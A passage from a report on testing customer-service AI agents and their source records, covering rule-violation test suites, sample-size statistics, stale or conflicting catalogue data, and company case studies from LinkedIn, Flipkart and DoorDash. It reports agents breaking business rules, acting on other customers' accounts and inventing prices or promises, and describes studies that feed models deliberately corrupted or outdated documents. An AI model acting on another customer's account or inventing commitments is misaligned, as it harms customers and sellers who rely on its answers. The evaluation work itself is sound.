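The first line gives two situations in which the agent may accept a return, and the second gives two in which it must refuse. Each situation becomes a test with three parts. For example, *given* that the printer arrived 12 days ago, the box is open and the printer works, *when* the customer asks to return it, *then* the agent must not accept. For the late return, the tester should specify a printer that works, because a faulty one might still be under guarantee.

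A program sets up the matching order in the database, and a user simulator plays the customer. The simulator can follow any of 67 strategies, such as narrowly missing a condition (a return on day 31), stating a false premise or asking for a change to someone else's order. Some checks use fixed rules and others use a model judge, as in the simulated shop.

Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents from τ²-bench, the Sierra benchmark used in the study of false refund claims. Their method produced 551 test specifications, of which 88 per cent were correct. One of the incorrect specifications banned duplicate items in an exchange, although the tool explicitly allows them. Staff should therefore read the extracted rules before anyone relies on the results.

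| Model behind the agents | Rules broken, AgenTest | Rules broken, three other methods combined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 | 26 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 121 | 49 |

In these figures, each broken rule counts once, no matter how many conversations broke it, whereas RAG-TESTER counts every failed answer. Counting distinct rules is more useful for deciding what to repair. The count is also fairly reliable here, because two of the researchers reviewed every AgenTest conversation and every violation that the other methods reported.

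When the simulated customer simply asked for what the test required, the DeepSeek agents broke only six rules in 504 conversations. Two more rounds with the strategies brought the total to 89. Choosing strategies at random worked almost as well as learning from earlier failures, with 84 rules broken, so a seller could start with a simple list of awkward customer behaviours.

The other methods still found 20 broken rules on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest missed, mostly in long conversations where the customer wanted several things. AgenTest checks one rule at a time, so a seller should also test some conversations that combine requests, such as a return and a new order.

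About half the rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, and over a third of those the Qwen agents broke, appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. Nearly all the cases where an agent acted on another customer's account involved these unstated rules. A seller should write such rules down and, where possible, enforce them in software.

### How many questions to ask

If an agent gets a share p of answers wrong, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the repeated MyCity question. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

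n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the seller can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. One failure in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Likewise, if the checker catches only 80 per cent of an agent's wrong answers, the seller needs 375 tests with no errors found, instead of 300, to reach the same limit.

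The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If only 60 of the seller's 300 questions concern prices and all are answered correctly, the upper limit on the error rate for prices is 5 per cent, not 1. It is better to divide the questions by field and ask more where a mistake does more harm. The limits below are illustrative.

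| Subject | Possible cost of a wrong answer | Acceptable error rate | Tests needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and minimum orders | The seller has to honour a price below cost | 1% | 300 |
| Returns and guarantees | A dispute over a refund | 2% | 150 |
| Answers missing from the records | The agent invents a promise | 2% | 150 |
| Technical specifications | The customer exchanges the printer | 5% | 60 |

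Within each group, the seller should choose products at random, or the result will apply only to the products it picked. To give an overall error rate, it also has to weight each group by its share of customers' questions. Suppose it finds three errors in 300 questions about prices and three in 60 about specifications. The combined rate is 6 out of 360, or 1.7%. But if three quarters of customers' questions concern specifications and the rest concern prices, the rate customers experience is 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5% = 4%.

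The tests also have to be independent. Six questions about each of 50 printers make 300 tests, but if one bad row makes all six fail together, they are worth little more than 50 independent tests. Even if every test passes, the error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that even the usual statistical corrections for such grouping understate the uncertainty when the questions come from only a few sources. With a large catalogue, it is better to ask one question about each of 300 products.

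Repeating a question doesn't add an independent test either, but it shows whether the answer is stable. In the canary study, between 1 and 3 per cent of results changed from one repeat to the next. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) looked at how many brands models name in their recommendations. One answer per question gave a reliability of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five answers gave 0.96. Recommendations are a different task, but both results suggest spending most of the budget on new questions. The seller can save repeats for questions where a mistake would be expensive and for those that have already failed once, because some answers vary much more than these averages, as they did with the MyCity chatbot.

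### Are customers' own questions harder?

All these calculations depend on the test questions resembling real ones. Critics often object that questions written from an FAQ are too easy, since they borrow its wording and always have an answer. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with real ones for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They generated 1,851 questions from its documents and collected 322 from students in a survey.

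| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

A generated question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas a student wrote "Timetable?" A quarter of the students' questions that had a source page were about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered.

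The choice of search method also depended on the questions. Adding keyword search improved results on the generated questions but not on the students', and it made each search slower. The two scores on the students' questions, 52.7 and 54.5 per cent, are too close to show that the ranking reversed, as Kucia and Gawlik claim. It is safer to conclude that the advantage disappeared. The survey may also exaggerate the difference between generated and students' questions, because people may write less on a form than they would to a chatbot.

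Generated questions are not always easier, though. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied the search system of Denmark's national encyclopedia, whose users often type just a topic, such as "human anatomy". A combination of keyword and embedding search returned articles for 72.2 per cent of real queries but did worse on generated ones, which used a wider vocabulary. The generated queries suggested that over 90 per cent of searches needed a language model to rewrite or expand them first, but only 27.8 per cent of the real ones did. These figures measure whether the search returned anything, not whether it returned the right article, but they still show that a seller can't correct for generated questions by assuming that its agent will do somewhat worse in practice.

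The usual remedy for unrealistic generated questions is to add real ones. Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026) did this in *chATLAS* for an assistant that searches the internal documents of a physics experiment at CERN. They had a model write questions in the roles of students, experienced analysts and experts, but acknowledged that these did not fully reproduce what users ask, so they added questions from the experiment's help forum. However, they kept only threads that someone had marked as solved or answered, which removes many of the questions an assistant ought to decline.

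Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before release. The printer seller can take them from support emails, call notes and website searches, including questions that staff could not answer. Even if the agent answered 100 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the seller still needs the larger generated set. The real questions can show which fields customers ask about, how they phrase their questions and how often the records have no answer, and the seller can then generate more questions to match. Once the agent has handled real customers, the seller can also replay whole conversations with each new version.

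## When the published record is missing, outdated or wrong

About half of the Warsaw students' questions had no single page that answered them. A seller's records have similar gaps, and some of their entries are outdated or wrong. An agent can then give a wrong answer however well it searches, and a checker that relies on the same records may miss the error.

### Sites that the agent cannot read

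Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026), in *AX is the New AEO*, had four agent systems answer buyers' questions about 1,056 real businesses. The researchers work at ora, a company that scores websites on how easily agents can read them, and they used ora's scores to choose the businesses. Half had high-scoring sites and half had low-scoring ones, and the researchers matched the two groups on how well known the businesses were. The agents ran on Claude and GPT models and could search the whole web. Each agent answered every question, on pricing, features or setup, three times.

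To grade the answers, the researchers loaded each site in a full browser and saved what it published, including pages that had blocked the agents. They got usable facts for 131 businesses. A correct fact scored one point, a less precise version half a point, and a wrong or missing fact zero. The table compares answers the agents built only from the business's own site with answers that used other sources, for the same business, agent and type of question.

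| | Own site only | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all questions | 48.3% | 34.3% |
| Score, pricing | 60.4% | 36.9% |
| Score, features | 45.6% | 38.8% |
| Score, setup | 23.9% | 23.5% |
| Answers with none of the requested facts | 6.7% | 25.0% |

Answers from the business's own site got 4 per cent of the requested facts wrong and left out 29 per cent. Answers from other sources got 6 per cent wrong and left out 45 per cent, so most of the difference came from omissions. Finder and colleagues conclude that wrong facts "barely move", but an agent that states fewer facts also has fewer chances to be wrong. Of the facts that the agents did state, about 6 per cent (4 of 71) were wrong when they came from the business's own site and 11 per cent (6 of 55) when they came from other sources, which is nearly twice the error rate.

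The agents had to answer, so the study has no abstention rate. In about 99 per cent of the runs that hit a dead end on a site, the agent answered from whatever it found elsewhere. After HashiCorp's site blocked one agent twice, for example, the agent searched the web seven times and ended up on two competitors' blogs. Agents disclosed that they could not reach the business in 15.9 per cent of answers about hard-to-read sites, compared with 3.6 per cent for readable ones.

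These results don't prove that a more readable site leads to more accurate answers overall. The two groups of businesses scored 51.7 and 49.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two agents that read the most text also gained little or nothing from staying on the business's own site.

A seller's own agent can query the catalogue, so it depends less on web pages than a purchasing agent that a business customer may send. PPC Land's *AI agents can't read pricing on a third of top B2B sites* reports that an agent researching 100 business software products encountered access errors in nearly a third of its runs.

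### Prices that no page gives

Finder and colleagues graded only facts that a site published. A smaller study by BeSeenByAI, which sells services that make companies more visible to AI systems, looked at missing prices. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), the company asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for the prices of 136 brands whose websites showed none. The assistants gave a price in 78.5 per cent of their responses, compared with 96.7 per cent for 50 pages that did show one.

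A price from another website may be right, so 78.5 per cent is not an error rate. The assistants disagreed with one another on 38 of the sites where their prices could be compared (39.2 per cent), and the researchers checked all 38 by hand. Ten disagreements involved a wrong number and six involved a different business with the same name. In another 17, the assistants quoted different plans or billing periods. Four differences were trivial, and one was the researchers' own mistake. Clear errors therefore affected about 16 per cent of the comparable sites. A checker that compared only the numbers would have reported more than twice as many errors.

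BeSeenByAI also found that a third of 1,101 pricing pages showed no price to an automated reader. About six in ten of these omissions were accidental. In some cases the price appeared only after the browser ran a script, which a simple page fetch doesn't do. A seller can check for this fault by fetching its own pages without running scripts.

### Pages that leave the question open

A page can also be readable and still not contain enough to answer a customer. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, rate each purchase term on a merchant's site in one of three ways:

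- *Determinate* means that the site's own statements fix the value, what it applies to and when.
- *Indeterminate* means that someone has read the page but cannot fix the value.
- *Unknown* means that the agent could not see the evidence.

"Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply" is indeterminate because it doesn't specify the exceptions, even if the seller stores it in a structured database field, whereas "No refunds" is determinate even though many customers would dislike it.

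The researchers, who work for the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, describe the work as a pilot. They first asked an agent to consider one purchase at each of four large merchants, with a fixed budget and a refund condition. The agent could not confirm that any of the offers met the instructions. An airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page but ruled out refunding part of the fare on another. A resort included a compulsory charge in its nightly rate but didn't mention tax. The resort did state its cancellation rule exactly, and that rule broke the customer's condition, so the agent could reject the offer without knowing the total price.

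A program then applied fixed rules to 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. It could determine the full cost of an order at only 18. Tax prevented this at 137 merchants and shipping at 41, and the program could not reach a decision on the other 134. The figure of 18 is low partly because the program counted a total as undecidable if a page stated that tax would apply but gave no rate, even though an agent could often look up the rate.

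The program also made mistakes. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues had an AI model review 192 of its verdicts on costs, delivery and returns, and the model agreed with 62 per cent. It agreed with only 28 per cent of the verdicts that reported conflicting terms, mostly because the program had treated two clauses of one policy as two different policies.

### Which errors in the documents do the most harm

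In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) damaged documents on purpose to test what happens when an agent reads a page that is wrong, which neither study above measured. They turned 14,042 exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles, then had a language model write twelve damaged versions of each, covering four types of damage in subtle, moderate and obvious forms. Five models answered 700 of the questions, given the top five search results. The table gives the results for three of the models, averaged over the three degrees of damage.

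| Documents available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct articles | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| A plausible wrong answer in place of the right one | 74.7% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| A statement that contradicts the right answer | 89.2% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| A mistyped number | 96.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Vague filler on the same topic | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
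| All versions mixed together | 95.0% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Fluent wrong answers did the most harm to most of the models, and the harm was almost the same however obvious they were. Moderate contradictions often did more harm than subtle or obvious ones, but a language model assigned these labels and nobody checked whether people would agree.

The multiple-choice format makes the other two types of damage look less harmful than they are. An article with a mistyped number still named the right option, so a model could copy the letter and ignore the number. The filler must have revealed the answer too, because Llama scored 94 per cent with it and 42 per cent without any documents. In a shop, the number is usually the answer, so a missing digit in a price would mislead the customer. The format also gave the models no credit for pointing out a conflict or declining to answer.

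Claude Opus 4.6 resisted false documents best, although Qwen3-32B had answered more questions correctly without any documents. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy without documents does not reliably predict how well it resists false ones. Having correct copies alongside the false ones seems to help. In the mixed collection, about 79 per cent of the retrieved text was damaged, yet accuracy was far higher than when every available article contained a wrong answer.

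An agent's instructions also affect how much harm an outdated page does. *Stale-Document Poisoning* gave two small models an outdated medical document on questions that they had answered correctly without it. The document changed 30 per cent of one model's answers and 37 per cent of the other's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. Many sellers give their agents the same instruction to prevent invented answers, but it can also make an outdated page more harmful.

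### Past replies from staff as a reference

If web pages are unreliable, a seller might use its employees' past replies as the ground truth. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, at a bank that pays customers for referring friends. The researchers work at T-Tech and built the agent that now answers questions about the referral programme.

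They used a model to split 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims and check each claim against the documents and customer records that the agent could use. The model found full support for 74.8 per cent of the claims. Only 54.8 per cent of the replies contained no unresolved claims.

Most of the unsupported claims were probably true. A manual review suggested that operators had made mistakes in at most about 5 per cent of the examples. About half of the unsupported claims lacked support because customer data, such as the status of a particular application, was missing or incomplete. Others relied on rules that were missing from the agent's documents. For instance, one operator told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours, and an editor then added that rule to the documents.

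The checking model was also designed to err towards flagging claims. In a test on 100 examples, it caught 90 per cent of the claims that lacked full support, but a third of its warnings were false alarms. If those rates hold for all the claims, the true share without full support is about 0.252 × 0.66 / 0.90, or 18 per cent instead of 25.

Stoianov and colleagues therefore treat each reply as a set of separate claims. The unsupported ones go to editors and developers, who decide whether to add a document, extend a tool or leave the matter to staff. The supported ones become targets for training. In simplified form, an answer earns

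reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the agent's own claims that its retrieved evidence supports, and c is the share of the operator's supported claims that the answer covers. Suppose an operator made four claims about a printer order, one of them from an email that the agent cannot open. The other three are the targets. An agent that gives two of them and nothing else earns 1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3) = 0.77. If it adds an invented delivery date, p falls to 2/3 and the reward to 0.51. It loses nothing for leaving out the email.

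An early experiment isolated the effect of dropping the operators' unsupported claims from the targets. A judge found hallucinations in 39.1 per cent of the agent's text answers when all the claims were targets, and in 32.5 per cent when only the supported ones were. The hallucinations here include broken response rules as well as unsupported statements. The share of replies that met the customer's need also fell, from 72.6 to 68.3 per cent.

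The final agent, trained with further rewards and penalties, had a hallucination rate of 8.6 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for the same base model trained to imitate a stronger model. In a live trial with about 17,500 conversations for each system, the new agent closed 80.8 per cent without a human operator, compared with 63.3 per cent for the bank's older scripted bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours, which suggests that the agent wasn't just ending conversations early. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7 per cent of its work. But the trial compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much the treatment of claims contributed.

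Even the human labels in this study needed checking. Reviewers flagged errors in 139 of 1,025 answers because their screen had garbled currency symbols that customers had seen correctly.

### Comparing the sources before testing the agent

A seller can find many of these problems before it asks the agent anything, by comparing its web pages, FAQ and catalogue with one another. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, sort such differences into varying levels of detail, direct conflicts, changes over time and missing entries. Their categories come from Wikipedia and its database, but they suit a shop too. The label-printer seller might find the following:

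| Subject | Web page | FAQ | Catalogue | Difference | Source that governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 169 euros | Not covered | 189 euros | Change over time | Catalogue |
| Guarantee | 36 months | 24 months | 24 months | Direct conflict | Catalogue, once someone has confirmed it |
| Opened goods | "30-day returns" | Only if faulty | No field | Level of detail | FAQ |
| Return postage | "Free returns" | Not covered | No field | Missing entries | None until the returns department decides |

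The seller should decide which source is authoritative for each field, since the catalogue may be the best record of prices but contain nothing about returns. The bank's agent uses a similar list, which sets out what each document covers and which takes precedence. Choosing the value found in most sources is a poor substitute. The FAQ and the catalogue agree on 24 months, for example, but one may have been copied from the other.

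A program can compare prices, but finding conflicts between written rules is harder because there are so many pairs to check. A set of 1,755 clauses has about 1.5 million. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) first searches for clauses that are likely to conflict, then has a language model judge each of those pairs. The researchers tested this on a local government's staff policies, into which they had inserted 100 contradictions. When given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 found 81 contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When also given the five clauses on either side of each, it found 76 and raised five false alarms. The neighbouring text often contained an exception that reconciled the two rules, and the program in the merchant pilot tended to miss such exceptions.

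The models found most contradictions within a single document but only 55 to 59 per cent of those between documents. A seller comparing a web page with an FAQ is therefore likely to miss some. The method found five genuine contradictions in published policies, including two university rules that required differently named forms for the same report.

Two rules conflict only if some customer falls under both. A 30-day return period for consumers and a 14-day period for businesses are compatible if each page makes clear whom it covers.

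A governing source can still be wrong. If 2 per cent of the catalogue's prices are wrong and the agent repeats the catalogue exactly, the agent will give the wrong price for those products and the checker will report no price errors. The seller can estimate the share of wrong prices by comparing a random sample of catalogue rows with recent invoices.

### A price that changes before the check

Suppose the printer's price rises from 189 to 199 euros at noon on 14 December. An employee enters the change in the catalogue at 12:20, and the checker runs at 18:00. The table shows four answers from that day.

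| Time and answer | Price in force | Catalogue at that moment | Verdict using the 18:00 catalogue | Verdict using dated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:50, 189 euros | 189 | 189 | Wrong | Correct |
| 11:50, 199 euros | 189 | 189 | Correct | Wrong |
| 12:10, 189 euros | 199 | 189 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 12:40, 189 euros | 199 | 199 | Wrong | Wrong |

An answer is correct if it gives the price in force at the time. If a wrong answer matches the catalogue price at that time, as at 12:10, the agent may have copied the catalogue correctly, in which case the fault lies in the late entry. If a wrong answer differs from the catalogue price, as at 12:40, the agent may have read an old copy or miswritten the price. To tell these cases apart, the seller needs a history of both the prices in force and the catalogue prices, with each value's start and end time and the time when someone entered it.

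False alarms can outnumber real errors when the checker uses a later version of the catalogue than the one in force during the conversation. If each price changes about once in 30 days and the checker runs a day after the conversation, roughly 3 per cent of correct price answers will no longer match. With a true error rate of 1 per cent, about three out of four warnings would be false. In tests before release, the seller can avoid this by giving the agent and the checker the same frozen copy of the catalogue. The seller still needs some tests with changing prices to find out whether the agent is slow to pick up updates.

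Dates also help the agent, but expiry dates help more than publication dates. *Stale-Document Poisoning* showed models 50 old recommendations and varied only the date of the question, so that each recommendation was sometimes valid and sometimes not. Publication dates alone changed the answers little. When the prompt stated when the recommendation expired, two large models switched to the current answer in 47 to 50 of the 50 cases. Smaller models improved less. "Valid until noon on 14 December" is therefore a better label for a price than "updated on 3 March".

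Yadav's storage method also records both kinds of time, and it removes an old value from search results as soon as a newer one contradicts it. In Yadav's own tests, this raised accuracy on changing facts from 20–47 per cent to at least 95 per cent.

The answer of 189 euros given at 11:50 was correct, but a business that orders after lunch will pay 199. If the seller had already scheduled the increase, a sufficient answer should mention it.

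### When the record cannot settle a claim

The seller should count "not in the record" as a separate verdict and also note why the record failed, because each cause needs a different fix.

| What the checker finds | Example | Reply that passes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source covers the claim | The Bluetooth field is empty | The seller has no information on this | Product staff fill in the field |
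| The source is too vague | "Exceptions apply" | The rule, with a warning that there are exceptions | The returns department lists them |
| Sources disagree and none governs | Two pages give different delivery times | The agent offers to have staff confirm | Someone names the governing source |
| The checker cannot open the source | The page times out | No verdict yet | The checker tries again |

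The last case is common enough to matter. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues repeated most of their checks on 330 merchants a day later, 323 of 21,120 results changed. Only four switched between pass and fail. In nearly all the others, the program could decide a term on one day but not on the other.

Unsettled claims also make an error rate less certain. In the pilot, two results had the same score of 50, but one rested on 15 per cent of the planned evidence and the other on 90 per cent. The researchers recalculated each score twice, counting every missing item first as a fail and then as a pass. This gave a range of 7.5 to 92.5 for the first result and 45 to 55 for the second.

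The printer seller can do the same. Suppose a test produces 400 claims, of which the records support 300, contradict 20 and leave 80 open. The error rate among the settled claims is 20/320, or 6.25 per cent. Among all 400, it could be as low as 5 per cent if every open claim is true, or as high as 25 per cent if every one is false. If staff investigate a random 40 of the open claims and find ten false, the best estimate is that 20 of the 80 are false, which makes the overall error rate about (20 + 20)/400, or 10 per cent.

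## Testing before release and repairing what fails: LinkedIn and Flipkart

After estimating its agent's error rate, a seller still has to decide whether to release the agent and what to fix. Several companies have described how they do this. LinkedIn replays past support conversations, and Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, has staff compare product recommendations with its listings.

### Replaying 100 support conversations

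LinkedIn's support agent answers questions from help articles, learning material and product documentation. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the agent by replaying 100 anonymised support interactions several times each. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Version | Answers with a hallucination | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
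| Plain retrieval | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Agent that alternates reasoning and searching | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent that searches through OpenAI's tool interface | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full support agent | Under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to requiring the full agent to build its answers from the retrieved articles, not from what the model learned in training. The agent is unlikely to have avoided unsupported claims by refusing more often, because it gave more complete answers than the other agents.

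The rate of below 0.1 per cent is less precise than it looks, because the test used only 100 different interactions. Unless the team ran each one more than ten times, the judge must have found no hallucinations at all. Even with none found in 100 different interactions, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

It also depends on the judge. Three reviewers who did not know which version they were reading labelled 100 support chats, and the judge agreed with them 87 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 76 per cent without the judge's score for whether the articles support the answer, and to 67 per cent when the judge gave only a single overall score. These figures cover several aspects of quality, so they don't show how many hallucinations the judge missed. LinkedIn also uses scores from GPT-4.1 to choose between prompts, so the chosen prompts may suit this judge better than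 they suit customers.

Wang and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that they cannot attribute to the retrieved articles. (The 21.9 per cent estimated for the Korean service also included irrelevant answers and wrong refusals, so the two rates are not comparable.) Their measure tests whether an answer is faithful to the articles, not whether it is correct, so an agent that repeats an old refund deadline from a help article passes. LinkedIn reduces this risk by searching only the latest snapshot of its content, which excludes retired articles but not published ones that are wrong.

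### What LinkedIn measured in live use

LinkedIn then randomly assigned users to its original agent or the new system for two weeks. The new system resolved 42.7 per cent of product and technical questions without a human, compared with 33.7 per cent for the original, and completed 66.6 per cent of cancellations without one, compared with 61.9 per cent. On 356 labelled decisions for each system, the new one sent 68.8 per cent of conversations to the right support queue, compared with 38.2 per cent for the original.

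The team did not report a hallucination rate for live conversations. A customer who believes a wrong answer may not ask for a human, so the conversation counts as resolved. LinkedIn's satisfaction scores and user ratings did not get worse, but a customer given the wrong refund deadline may leave a good rating before discovering the mistake. To check accuracy directly, LinkedIn would have to compare a random sample of live answers with current policy.

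### Checking Flipkart's phone recommendations

Flipkart's system writes outreach messages and does not answer customers' questions live. *Bridging Search and CRM* (Kulkarni, A. and Shah, 2026) describes how it selects people who searched for something like "best smartphones" but clicked on nothing. One agent looks for suitable phones in online reviews. Another matches them to Flipkart's catalogue and replaces the specifications from the web with the catalogue's. A review agent then compares the specifications in the draft with the product's record, checks the launch date online and drops any phone that fails. The customer receives two or three recommendations on WhatsApp the next day.

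Staff checked 2,218 recommendations from 730 searches. Every specification matched the listing exactly in 99.1 per cent of them, and the launch date was right in 99.2 per cent. About 20 recommendations had at least one wrong specification, and about 18 had a wrong launch date. If the errors are independent, a message recommending three phones has a 2.7 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong specification.

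All these figures come from the system with its review agent. The paper doesn't report accuracy without that agent, so we can't tell how many errors the review removed. The drafts may already have been accurate, because the specifications came from the catalogue. The paper does compare two ways of coordinating the agents, which broke instructions in 8.5 and 35.4 per cent of cases. But those instructions concerned matters such as when to mention a launch date, so the comparison doesn't show whether the date was right.

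To find out whether a review step is worth using, a seller should have staff label the drafts as well as the final messages. The seller can then count the errors the review removed, the errors it missed and the correct products it dropped.

Kulkarni and colleagues did not report checking the prices, although each message contains one and Flipkart's prices depend on the customer's account and current offers. A price that was right when the system wrote the message may have changed by the next day. The review agent and the staff both checked specifications against the listings, so neither would have caught a mistake in a listing.

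### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A failed test does not show what needs repair. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system for a financial platform whose customers ask about matters such as withdrawals and trading fees. For each question, the system saves the FAQ entries it found, their order and its final choice, so reviewers can see at which step it lost the right entry.

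The system runs three searches: one by keyword, one by similarity to the entries' titles and one by similarity to their descriptions. It combines them by giving each entry d the score

S(d) = Σ w / (40 + rank)

where the sum covers the searches that found the entry, rank is its place in each one and w is that search's weight (1.05, 0.85 and 1.00). An entry that comes tenth in all three scores 2.90/50 = 0.058. One that comes first in the keyword search but is missing from the others scores only 1.05/41 = 0.026. A second model, the reranker, reorders the best 50 entries. A language model then selects an entry, asks the customer for more information or passes the conversation to staff.

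In a test with 309 questions, the language model chose the right entry 251 times. Going by the published percentages, in ten of the other 58 cases the right entry was not among the 50 that the search found. In five, the reranker put it below the top 20, and the language model received only those 20. In the remaining 43, the model received the right entry but chose something else. Replacing the model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point.

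The place to repair depends on what the saved record shows. The table applies the scheme to the printer seller.

| What the record shows | Where the fault lies | Printer example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved entry answers the question | Retrieval or a gap in the FAQ | Nothing about return postage | Write the entry, or improve the search if it exists |
| The right entry is far down the list | Ranking | The returns entry is below several on delivery | Train the reranker with the returns entry as right and the others as wrong |
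| The right entry is near the top, but the model chooses another | Selection | The model applies the guarantee entry to an unwanted printer that works | Change the prompt or train the model on the corrected choice |
| A business rule supplied misleading evidence | Policy | The rule for faulty goods applies to a printer that works | Correct the rule's condition |

Wu and colleagues first worked on the reranker, because it had put the right entry at the top for only 174 of the 309 questions. They trained it on past questions, each with one right entry and seven plausible wrong ones. Separately, they trained the final language model on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions. For example, when a customer wrote "Unfreeze my withdrawal", the original model asked for clarification, but the trained one chose the entry on withdrawal restrictions.

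They tested both repairs on 200 conversations kept out of training. The original system handled 173 correctly. The new reranker raised this to 177, the trained language model to 181, and both together to 185 (92.5 per cent). The trained model's larger gain is consistent with the count of 43 selection errors, but the difference of four conversations between the two repairs could be due to chance.

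After launch, reviewers approved 89.52 per cent of 1,508 conversations with the new system and 79.00 per cent of the same number with an older one. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so part of the difference may come from the questions customers asked.

Wu and colleagues also collect corrections from support staff. When the agent hands a conversation to staff, they see the entries it found and mark the right one. This adds little work, but it misses customers who accepted a wrong answer and left. Reviewers can also overlook an outdated entry, because the record will show that the search found it, the reranker put it first and the model chose it.

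### Trying a repair on simulated customers

DoorDash, an American delivery company, found that its support chatbot misread fields and suggested policies that did not exist. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, suspected that the chatbot received too many raw records. They added a step that turns the records into a short, structured summary, and tried dozens of versions on simulated customers based on past transcripts. Early versions sometimes left out details the chatbot needed.

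Hallucinations fell by 90 per cent in the simulations, and the team reports that the improvement carried over to live conversations. The team does not give the rates before and after, so the fall could have been from 10 per cent to 1 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, checked how realistic the simulations were by comparing how often customers ended up with a human agent. The share was 46 per cent in 302 simulated conversations and 44 per cent in 175 real ones. With so few conversations, the true difference could be as large as 11 percentage points. Even equal shares would not show that the chatbot makes the same mistakes in both.

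One published simulation shows why a test needs several checks. A customer whose food was missing asked whether they could use a $55 credit immediately, and the chatbot repeated the list of options without answering. The conversation passed the check for hallucinations but failed the checks for following policy and avoiding repetition.

### Correcting claims during a conversation

Some errors will remain after testing, but a seller can try to stop them before they reach the customer. The shopping agent in *RealWorldShop* has three guards that run before it sends a reply. One limits repeated searches. Another blocks recommendations that depend on a rejected product or an old requirement. The third, FabricationGuard, compares claims about a product's price, features, availability or compatibility with the latest catalogue results. It removes unsupported claims or rewrites them to show uncertainty.

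The paper gives an example of an error this should prevent. A customer asked whether a digital piano would connect to an old speaker with a 6.35 mm cable. An agent replied that it should, because most digital pianos support external speakers. The agent should have checked the piano's ports and asked about the speaker.

With all three guards, 82 per cent of simulated conversations ended in a usable purchase decision, and in 9 per cent the customer gave up early. Without them, the figures were 68 and 15 per cent. The researchers removed all three together, so the effect of FabricationGuard alone is unknown. It may be small, because the score for accurate and suitable recommendations fell only from 1.31 to 1.26 out of 2. The score for remembering what the customer had said fell much more, from 1.45 to 1.22, which suggests that the guard against old requirements had a larger effect.

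The paper does not report how much delay or expense the guards added, or how many true claims they removed. A seller can measure the delay by running the same conversations with and without the guards. It should also save each claim as originally written, because frequent corrections about Bluetooth, for example, would show that the catalogue needs a Bluetooth field.

### What a release rule could specify

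An overall score can hide a dangerous change. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes a release that raises accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent but breaks a compliance rule in 4 per cent of cases. Song proposes sorting every result into one of five classes: prohibited actions, incorrect conclusions, avoidable abstentions, appropriate abstentions and correct resolutions. This is a proposed method without experimental results, but it suits the errors in this report. The limits below are illustrative.

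| Result | Printer example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | The agent reveals another customer's negotiated price | None in any test |
| Serious wrong answer | A wrong price or minimum order | Error rate below 1% |
| Less serious wrong answer | A wrong label width | Error rate below 5% |
| Answer without a record | The agent promises Bluetooth although the field is empty | Below 2% of questions that the records can't answer |
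| Avoidable abstention | "I could not find the price", when the catalogue lists it | Below 5% of questions that the records can answer |

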